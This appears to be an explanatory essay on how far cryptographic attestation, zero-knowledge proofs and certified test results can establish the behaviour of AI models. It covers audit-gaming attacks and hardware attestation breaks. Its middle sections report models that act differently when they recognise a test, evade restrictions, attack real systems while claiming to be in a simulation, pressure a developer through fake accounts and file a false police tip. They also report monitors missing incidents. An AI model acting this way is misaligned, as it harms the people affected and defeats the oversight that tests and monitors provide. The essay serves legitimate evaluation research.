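Encryption now protects most web traffic from eavesdroppers, but it was a mistake for browsers to indicate this with a padlock, which suggested that a site was safe in general when only the connection was secure. A "verified AI" badge based on a proof of the model's identity would invite the same mistake, and perhaps a worse one, since patients care much more about whether a diagnosis is right than about which model made it.

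### Labels on images and headlines

Content credentials explain more than a browser padlock does, because they show viewers who made an image and how they edited it. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain responded to such information on social media posts. It often helped by making people more doubtful of deceptive images, especially when the record revealed that someone had combined several pictures into one.

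The results were worse when the record was incomplete or invalid, and in some cases participants disbelieved truthful images. They confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. But an editing program that does not support the standard can break the record of a truthful photograph. Websites also often discard credentials, so broken or missing records are likely to be common.

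Simpler labels can mislead as well. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to almost 5,000 people and labelled some of them as AI-generated. The label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a human or an AI had written it. Many assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had produced the whole article without human help. Readers took a label meant to identify the text's source as a warning about whether to believe it.

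These experiments measured first reactions to unfamiliar labels, and people may read them better with practice. But the padlock is a discouraging precedent, because people had seen it for more than two decades.

### Who can assess the evidence

Most people who rely on an AI system, including patients and radiologists, cannot assess a cryptographic proof about it. Their software can check whether a proof such as a zkSNARK is valid, but someone still has to know which model the commitment stands for, what tests that model passed, and whether the test cases resemble the hospital's own patients. Technical training does not always prevent misplaced trust. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust in models.

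In other areas, people deal with this problem by relying on others who can judge. Jacovi and Miller accept an expert's opinion as a legitimate basis for trusting an AI system, and treat the expert's own trustworthiness as a question of trust between people. A hospital's procurement team can compare the commitment with the one in the test report, ask how the testers chose their scans, and refuse a supplier that will not answer. The patient can then ask the hospital, in ordinary language, whether it used the version it tested and how often that version misses a tumour. Cryptography can support the answer to the first question. If either answer turns out to be false, the patient has a named institution to complain to.

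Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients trusted her and had no practical way to examine her degree. If medical schools had signed their degrees digitally, anyone who registered or employed her could have exposed the forgery in seconds. The signature could have protected her patients without their ever seeing it, but only if someone with the authority to stop her had checked it.

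## Whether a certified test result predicts behaviour in use

Even a genuine medical degree would only have shown that Zholia Alemi had passed her exams. Her patients would still have had to infer how well she would treat them. A hospital with a certified test score has to make a similar inference, from a test claim about scans the model has already analysed to a behaviour claim about next year's scans.

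People who build attested audits think the inference from a certified test result to behaviour in use is often good enough to act on, while people who want mathematical proofs of safety think it is too weak for powerful systems. Arithmetic explains some of this disagreement.

### How much a clean test rules out

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use, and testers try n of those inputs, chosen independently and at random. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance drops to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, the testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about

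3 / n

The hospital's trial of 3,000 scans, described earlier, relied on this rule.

| Clean tests | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

When a test finds failures, the same reasoning gives a range for the failure rate, such as the roughly 1.4 to 4 percent cited earlier for toxic replies in the Attestable Audits prototype.

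A computer can run three million short questions, but running that many long tasks is much harder. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run took between about 10 and 34 hours. Three million runs of 10 hours each would occupy about 3,400 machines for a year.

Requiring a test with no errors can also exclude good systems. System A misreads one scan in 10,000, so it has about a 74 percent chance of reading 3,000 scans without an error. If the hospital required 30,000 scans without an error, to establish a limit of one error in 10,000, A would pass only 5 percent of the time, even though its true error rate meets that limit. A fairer test would allow a few errors, but it would need even more scans to establish the same limit.

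The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but safety tests are often variations on a few themes. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published document on the model's abilities and risks. The quoted passage describes a test suite of many similar variants of three extreme scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. If a model handles every variant of a scenario in the same way, passing the whole suite provides only as much evidence as passing three independent tests. With n = 3, the exact formula allows a failure rate of up to 63 percent.

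Unreported attempts also weaken a result. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of a scan reader, each of which misreads 1 percent of scans, and tests each version on a different set of 300 scans. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of them gets one. The company can then publish a valid attestation for that version, even though it is no more accurate than the others. A public log would expose this only if the company had to register every attempt before seeing the result.

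### When use differs from the test

Even a very large test measures performance only on inputs like the ones in it. Suppose version 4.2 of the scan reader misreads 0.1 percent of adults' scans and 10 percent of children's. If 1 percent of the test scans are of children, the certificate will show an error rate of about 0.2 percent. A children's hospital that buys version 4.2 will get an error rate of 10 percent, even though the weights are the same and the certificate is accurate.

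The certificate could give a separate score for children if someone asked for one. But a test of 5,000 scans would include only 50 of children, and even with no failures on those 50, the true failure rate for children could plausibly be as high as 6 percent.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*, make the same criticism of methods for certifying that a secret model treats different groups fairly. Some of these methods use a fixed set of data, so they cannot guarantee fairness once the people using the service change.

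Random tests are even less informative about users who look for failures. Suppose that one prompt in a million gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions. A test of 500 random prompts has one chance in 2,000 of finding such a prompt. An attacker can run a search program for weeks, then post a successful prompt online. If 10,000 of the next million requests are copies of it, the failure rate rises from one in a million to 1 percent, although the model has not changed. Certified robustness accounts for attackers, but only those who make small changes to a particular input.

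### A 99 percent certificate for a 30 percent model

In these examples the developer was honest, or at worst lucky. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest developer could do. In its example, an insurance company uses a secret model to approve or deny claims and saves money with every denial. An auditor requires the model to be more than 95 percent accurate on a set of past claims. The company commits to its model and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model meets this standard. Customers later receive proofs that the committed model decided their claims.

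This chain of evidence has a gap if the company sees the audit data before it commits to a model, because it can then prepare a model that does well on those claims and badly on others. In one experiment, a model certified at over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data scored less than 30 percent on fresh samples from the same distribution. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50 percent.

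Luck and colleagues ran the experiment on six standard datasets, which cover subjects such as employment, credit and crime. The audit usually used 1,000 records, and the researchers set aside 30 percent of each dataset to measure how the model would perform in use. They also cheated a fairness audit, which compared how often the model gave men and women a positive answer. The difference between the two rates was close to zero on the audit data and close to the maximum on other data. Some of the attacks worked even when the company knew only a small part of the audit data. Standard statistical comparisons of the training and audit data regularly failed to reveal the attacks.

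Nobody had to break the cryptography, because the statement that the company proved was true. If h is the committed model, S the audit data and t the highest error rate the auditor will accept, the proof established that

error of h on S ≤ t

The auditor wanted to know something else:

error of h on new cases like those in S ≤ t

Sampling theory connects the two statements only if nobody chose h with knowledge of S. Similarly, if pupils see the exam questions the night before, careful marking will not show how well they know the subject.

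Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification systems and found six at least partially vulnerable, although three of those papers gave too little detail for a firm verdict. An extra proof that the company had trained its model correctly would not have prevented the attack. Protected hardware would not have prevented it either, because it would measure the same high score on the same data. An attested score on a public benchmark therefore has the same weakness.

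The evidence is strongest for decision trees, which sort each case by a series of simple comparisons. Luck and colleagues proved mathematically that the attack works for these models. Their experiments on neural networks are preliminary. The 30 percent figure shows how inaccurate a valid certificate can be when the provider wants to deceive, but it is not an estimate for commercial language models.

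### Committing before the questions exist

The repair is mostly a matter of changing the order of events:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample of cases and sends it to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model meets the standard on this sample.

The commitment fixes the model before anyone draws the test questions, so the provider cannot fit the model to them. Luck and colleagues proved that a pass then supports a claim about the model's behaviour on new cases from the same distribution, within a stated margin.

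Suppose the hospital wants a scan reader with an error rate of at most 2 percent and accepts a margin of 1 percentage point. The auditor draws 40,000 scans and passes any model that misreads at most 3 percent of them. A model that meets the 2 percent target has less than one chance in 1,000 of failing, and a model with a true error rate above 4 percent has less than one chance in 1,000 of passing. A model with a true error rate between 2 and 4 percent could pass or fail. With 10,000 scans, the auditor would need a margin of 2 percentage points and could rule out only error rates above 6 percent.

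The cryptography for such an audit can run quickly if the model is simple. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments and zero-knowledge proofs with coin tossing, a way for two parties to produce random numbers that neither controls. For a model of 100 small decision trees and a dataset of 10,000 samples, the fairness proof takes 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check.

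Finding the cases is harder because the provider sees the questions during the audit, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version. If a radiologist spent five minutes establishing the correct answer for each scan, 40,000 scans would take more than 3,300 hours. Luck and colleagues suggest either using secure multiparty computation to hide the questions from the provider while the model answers them, or checking the model continuously on users' data. Google's double-blind trial of Gemini aimed to hide the questions with protected hardware instead.

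The repair does not solve the children's hospital's problem either, because the guarantee covers only the distribution the auditor sampled from. It also does not cover properties that no test set can measure well, such as differential privacy. Some developers prove that they trained a model with differential privacy, but Luck and colleagues showed that a provider who controls the training data can obtain a valid proof for a model with much worse privacy than the certificate implies. They leave this problem open.

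### Models that recognise a test

If an auditor draws scans at random from real patients, an AI scan reader cannot distinguish the test from ordinary use. AI agents are harder to test this way because the most important situations are rare and dangerous. Testers have no random sample of real opportunities for blackmail, for example, so they have to invent them, and a model may detect that they are artificial.

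Anthropic withheld the full results for the blackmail, murder and fraud scenarios from Haiku 4.5's system card because the model had frequently remarked that it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised tests without mentioning it. An attestation would therefore have certified results that Anthropic did not trust to represent the model's behaviour in real situations.

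Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding information from users, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But when they altered the model's written reasoning, the model acted covertly less often if the reasoning mentioned a test and more often if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

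The incidents of 2026 involved the opposite mistake. In the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic analysed in September, each model was told that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic reran parts of this incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue the task, and that Anthropic itself had relied too heavily on the model's own account of what it believed.

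The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used false identities to press a real developer to approve harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, but the problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

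These incidents also show how much a failure rate depends on the conditions. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found seven runs this serious, or roughly one in 70 million. When it recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Even a random sample of three million transcripts would probably have contained no such run, and applying the 3/n rule to that sample would have revealed nothing about how the model behaves in those conditions.

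Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved badly in about 30 percent of the recreated runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the newer models being better at noticing a test. Anthropic hypothesizes that changes to training helped. But it found that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is cautious about applying the figure to real situations. If the models behaved better only because they noticed the test, the improvement could disappear in use.

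Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves less weight. Suppose a model passes 500 tests but recognises 450 of them as tests. If it behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested, only the other 50 are informative, and the highest plausible failure rate rises from 0.6 percent to about 6 percent. Testers cannot simply discard the recognised tests, because the model may not mention recognising them.

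Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious developer can train a model with hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

### Known models on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed further incidents in which nobody doubted which models had acted. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions on data, and submitting a sensitive form. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents and reports that they had "minimal real-world impact".

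Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, it used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the website gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

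The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic was running its own model, so it did not need proof that Haiku 4.5 had written the tip. Such proof could have helped the police trace the tip, but it would have been equally valid if the model had not submitted the form. An attestation of the instructions would have confirmed that the model had received them, including the gap in them that allowed it to submit the form.

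A good score on another safety test would not have ruled out this behaviour either. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic says newer Claude models no longer show the misaligned behaviour behind the blackmail threats. Anthropic thinks Haiku 4.5 wrote the police tip as example content and was not trying to mislead anyone, so a model could pass every blackmail test and still submit the form.

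Most of the October cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Ordinary users often ask for persistence, so a test that penalised it everywhere would reject useful models. A better test would check whether the model can tell when an obstacle is there for a reason. The testers would have to decide which obstacles those are.

### Fresh questions, monitoring and expiry dates

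Fresh, secret questions make a test result more informative, and cryptography can show that the auditor used them properly. The provider publishes a dated commitment in a public log, and the auditor later publishes a commitment to the questions. Once the auditor reveals the questions, anyone can check the order of events. The log cannot show that the questions stayed secret or that they resemble real use.

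For agents, testers can also make the tests more realistic, or base them on situations that have already gone wrong. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the Mythos 5 incident. None of them gave the model a task with no permitted solution together with mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real. Anthropic has since added such a test, but expects that other gaps remain. It describes building tests that represent how a model behaves in use as an open research problem.

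Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it examines real use. Suppose the hospital reads about 1,670 scans a month with version 4.2 and asks a radiologist to check a random 300 of them. If the error rate rose to 2 percent, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be about 0.2 percent. The hospital would almost certainly notice within a month, but by then version 4.2 would have misread about 33 scans. This arrangement is reasonable if another doctor will catch most errors in time, but not if a single failure is catastrophic.

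Software can stop some actions before they do harm. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviours in the September incidents. Other monitors, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic built tools after the October cases that blocked all of those cases in testing. But the engineers already knew the cases, so this result has the same weakness as an audit whose questions the developer has seen. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works reliably.

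Researchers can also use interpretability, which means looking inside a model for signs of what it is representing while it works. If they could reliably detect that a model had silently recognised a test, they could give that test less weight. Anthropic tried to compare the models' statements with their internal states in the September incidents, and found only weak evidence that Mythos 5's statements sometimes differed from its internal state or were more confident. This is a reason to investigate further, but it is too weak to certify that a model has no hidden behaviour.

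None of these methods can establish how a model will behave next year, so certificates need expiry conditions like those Brundage and colleagues propose for audit reports. A certificate should lapse when the model or its users change, and the auditor should stop reusing test questions once the provider has seen them. Comparing hashes cannot detect a change of users. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the hash of version 4.2 stays the same, so staff have to notice that the old test no longer covers all the patients.

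## What must still be trusted after a proof has been checked

A hospital that compares the hash of its scan reader with the published hash of version 4.2 must trust the publisher of that hash, the developer of the comparison software, and the maker of the chip that measured the program. Yet some companies, mostly in blockchain, call systems built on checks like this "trustless". Critics reply that cryptography only moves trust from one party to another. Tracing a single answer back to everyone it depends on helps to judge between these views.

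### An attested answer

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, offers a service that runs them on protected machines. Its *Remote Attestation* explains how a customer can check such a machine before sending it data. Suppose the scan reader runs on a similar service and returns "no tumour" with a valid attestation.

The hospital depends on Cohere, which supplies the checking software. The software runs on the hospital's own machines and does not connect if a check fails, but if a bug made it accept bad evidence, the hospital would see nothing unusual. The software also relies on an Nvidia service to check whether the GPU's measurements match Nvidia's list. On machines with Intel processors, an Intel service evaluates the evidence, and the software verifies Intel's signature on the result. Intel offers proof that this service runs unmodified code, which guards against a dishonest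 employee, but the proof comes from Intel's own chips.

Someone also has to publish the list of expected measurements. Cohere does this in signed releases, and a public log records the signatures. Anyone who could add a release to the list could approve a program that copies every scan. Bicakci points out that the evidence is also weaker when the list is out of date, since an old list might still include a version with a known flaw.

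Whoever wrote the measured program must also be honest and competent, because the program sees the scan unencrypted. Cohere writes this program but publishes the source code, and anyone who compiles that code should get the same measurement. This "reproducible build" lets outsiders connect the running program to code they can read. It helps only if somebody reads the code, and if the compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, is sound.

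Anyone relying on a chip's report must trust the chip makers to design the isolation correctly, protect the secret keys in their chips, and certify only genuine chips. Whoever holds a chip's signing key can produce a valid report for a program that never ran. In their work on attesting language models, Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly assume that Intel's processor and Nvidia's H100 work as described.

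The cloud operator controls the building and often supplies the firmware that starts the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, describes commercial protected machines as "essentially collaboration products between hardware vendors and cloud operators". A customer who wants to avoid trusting the operator therefore still depends on it.

If the answer comes with a test score, the hospital also depends on whoever chose the test scans.

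### Thompson's compiler

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, explained why reading source code is not enough to trust a program (Thompson, 1984). He described two changes to a compiler. The first makes the compiler mistranslate the login program, which then accepts a password Thompson chose as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change.

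But a compiler is also a program, and people use one version to build the next. Thompson's other change makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it translates that code. Thompson compiles the altered source once, then deletes both changes from it. The source is now clean, but the compiler still inserts the changes into each new version built with it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

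This limits what a reproducible build can show. If Cohere and the hospital compile the same source with the same corrupted compiler, they get the same measurement even though both copies contain the hidden change.

An annotated edition of Thompson's lecture mentions a countermeasure, which David A. Wheeler worked out in a PhD dissertation:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler.
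2. Use the program this produces to compile the same source code again.
3. Compile the source code with the suspect compiler, and compare the result with the one from step 2, bit by bit.

If neither compiler contains hidden changes and the build is reproducible, the two results match. If the suspect compiler contains hidden changes, the results differ, unless the unrelated compiler contains the same changes. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in advance. The hospital still has to assume that nobody has done so, but this is a much weaker assumption than trusting one particular compiler.

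### Attacks on protected hardware

Thompson added that a fault planted in a processor's microcode, its lowest layer of instructions, would be almost impossible to detect. Recent attacks on attestation needed no planted fault. When chip makers brought protected execution to large servers, they weakened the encryption of memory so that it could cover a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this weakness in an attack disclosed in October 2025. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine whose status was fully up to date, which let them sign reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. On AMD's chips, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected machine. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put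 the cost at about $170,000.

A host that held such a key could tell the hospital that version 4.2 was running in a protected machine while actually running version 3 on an unprotected one and copying every scan.

The attack requires physical access to the server, and AMD and Intel both treat such attacks as outside their guarantee. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change the company's position. Schneier (2025) objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to protect against.

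The makers are right that their technical documents exclude such attacks. But Schneier's objection is strong when a customer wants protection from the cloud operator, because the operator has physical access to the server. Other people might gain access too. KU Leuven (2025), announcing a related attack called Battering RAM, mentions data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance, and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

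Some attacks don't need physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, a flaw ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026, let a malicious cloud host use software alone to read and change the memory of AMD's protected machines and forge their attestations. Mior, an attack published in November 2026, also let a host forge AMD's attestation reports, according to The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*.

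Chipmakers can often fix flaws of this kind. AMD's firmware fix for Mior dates from August, three months before the attack became public, and the company planned to send server makers another update in December. Customers remain exposed until the cloud operator installs the updates, but they can set their checking software to reject machines with older firmware.

The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to repair. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change how existing chips encrypt memory. Chuang and colleagues report that services have instead begun to restrict which machines they accept, for example by checking that a machine is in a secure data centre or that its chip is on a list of known chips.

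An ordinary attestation may not show where a machine is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, complains that reports from Google's protected machines did not show whether a machine was in one of Google's buildings. The author could start the same published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked identical. Intel has specified a format in which an operator can sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations issue endorsements that would work across several makers' chips. Intel also advises customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

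These measures make sense for customers who are happy to rely on a large cloud company's guards. But many customers adopted protected hardware so that they would not have to trust the operator, and these measures require them to trust it again.

### A zero-knowledge proof

Suppose the supplier sends a zero-knowledge proof, instead of an attestation, with each reading. The hospital then doesn't need to trust the supplier's hardware, because tampering with it can do no more to the evidence than make the proof fail.

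| Who must be honest or competent | With an attestation | With a zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Must isolate programs and certify only genuine chips | Not needed for the supplier's machines |
| Cloud operator | Must keep attackers away from the hardware | Not needed for a correct answer, but can read the scan |
| Holder of the signing key | Must keep the chip's key secret | No chip key; the publisher of the commitment still needs a key |
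| Author of the program | Must write a program that runs the right model and keeps no copies | Must translate the model correctly into the statement to prove |
| Author of the compiler | Must translate the measured program and the checker faithfully | Must translate the checker faithfully |
| Author of the checking software | Must reject bad evidence | Must reject bad evidence |
| Publisher of the expected hash or commitment | Must name the right program and model | Must name the right model |
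| Whoever chose the test | Must choose cases that resemble real use | Must choose cases that resemble real use |

The hospital still needs a reliable chip to run the checker, but it can choose the chip itself and repeat the check on one from another manufacturer. It can also use checkers written by different people. A formally verified checker further reduces the dependence on programmers, although somebody has to confirm that its formal guarantees are the right ones, as with FlashProve. The hospital also has to accept the mathematical assumptions behind the proof and, in some systems, a trusted setup.

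The proof doesn't stop the supplier from copying the scan, so a hospital that worries more about leaked scans than substituted models might reasonably prefer an attestation.

### Keys and certificates that fail

Neither method protects customers from a trusted publisher that signs something false. Nikon had this problem with content credentials on its Z6 III camera. The photographer Adam Horshack discovered that people could get the camera to sign false images as authentic. Nikon had released the feature on August 27, 2025 and confirmed the fault on September 4, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

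Nikon suspended the service. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, because images the camera had already signed would still have passed the check even if the camera were repaired. The revocation also removed the assurance from honest photographers' pictures, since their signatures relied on the same certificates.

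Revocation works only if the checking software looks for it. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some websites for verifying images continued to accept the false ones. If a thief stole the key that signs a scan reader's releases, the maker could revoke the key within an hour, but a hospital whose software never looked for revocations would still accept the thief's version.

A certificate can also be worthless when its signature is genuine. The privacy certifier TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews. Had it signed its seals digitally, every signature would still have been valid. It agreed to pay $200,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Its chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had conducted reviews in most cases. The FTC (2015) approved a final order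 that forbids the company to misrepresent its certification process. The remedy came from a regulator that could demand records and punish false statements.

A more recent case is still in dispute. Delve, a startup that uses AI to help companies show they comply with security and privacy rules, faced anonymous accusations in 2026 that it had faked compliance reports. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders deny this and call the accusations a smear campaign. The startup accelerator Y Combinator has removed Delve from its directory.

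Many of the accusations concern SOC 2 reports, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the accusations remain unproven. One accusation is that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. If so, a hash of the report could prove that nobody had edited it since the hash was made, but not that anyone had examined the client. Dated commitments to the evidence and the conclusions could at least show which came first.

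The accounting profession relies on people to catch such failures. Accountants from other firms inspect auditors' work as peer reviewers, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance for them as firms produce more SOC 2 reports.

### Using several platforms

One remedy for an unreliable component is to add a second, so that a false result gets through only if both fail at the same time. Suppose the supplier analyses each scan on protected machines from several chip makers, and the hospital accepts a reading only if all the machines agree. An attacker who has broken one platform can then block a reading but can't make the hospital accept a false one.

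The effect on secrecy is the opposite, because every platform receives a copy of the scan, and an attacker needs to break only one of them to read it. If each of n platforms has a chance p of being compromised, and the failures are independent, the chance that a false reading could pass is pⁿ, while the chance that the scan could leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5 percent, the figures are:

| Platforms | A false reading could pass | The scan could leak |
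|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

The same trade-off applies to a supplier that wants to keep its weights secret. TEE.fail describes a real example from Secret Network, a blockchain system that shared one master key among its validators, the machines that run the network. Chuang and colleagues broke one machine's protection and obtained the key for the whole network.

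Secure multiparty computation can avoid the trade-off by splitting a secret so that no single operator holds all of it, but it slows the work and adds network traffic. The hospital can also check one zero-knowledge proof on several of its own computers without giving anyone another copy of the scan.

Failures are rarely independent in practice. DDRop, a physical attack disclosed in September 2026, worked on both Intel's and AMD's chips. If there is a 2 percent chance that all the platforms share a flaw, the chance that a false reading could pass stays above 2 percent no matter how many platforms the supplier uses.

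Public logs also spread trust among many people, who can look for entries that should not be there. But the logs do little if nobody checks them, and an entry for a carelessly written program looks the same as any other.

### When moving trust is a gain

Calling any of these systems "trustless" is inaccurate, since each still depends on other people's honesty and competence. Trusting those people instead of the supplier can be an improvement if they have less reason to cheat or if more outsiders examine their work.

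An ordinary user is often better off trusting Intel's attestation than the supplier's word. A supplier can save money by switching to a cheaper scan reader, while Intel gains nothing from the switch and would risk its business with other customers by helping to forge an attestation. Suppose a hospital thinks 5 percent of suppliers would secretly switch versions if nobody could tell, but only one in 20 of those would attack the hardware to hide it. Attestation then reduces the risk of a secret switch from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, plus whatever risk the hospital assigns to the other links in the chain of trust. The gain is much smaller if the supplier keeps the servers in its own building and has a lot of money at stake, because the $1,000 cost of the equipment for attacking the hardware will not deter it.

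A few chip makers and cloud companies are easier for a regulator to supervise than thousands of businesses that use AI. The regulator can order these suppliers to install updates and fine them if they don't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to enforce rules on AI. Cloud companies' billing records are already usable for monitoring, though each company's records cover only its own customers. Chips that reliably measure how much computation they perform would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

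Rival states have the least to gain from cryptographic evidence. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, a Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust attestations from American chips, since the US government could pressure the chip makers. American inspectors would have similar doubts about chips in Chinese data centres, because the Chinese government could give its engineers years of physical access to them. *Beyond Training* examines 20 mechanisms for governing AI systems in operation and rates none of them as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself.

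Ansari argues that treaties should not wait for tamper-proof chips, because it would be enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering, as the International Atomic Energy Agency tries to do at nuclear sites. Current servers do not meet even this standard, because attacks like Battering RAM leave no trace.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit rivals better, because each side can write its own checker and run it on its own chips. But proofs of training still work only for small models, and they could not reveal an undeclared data centre.
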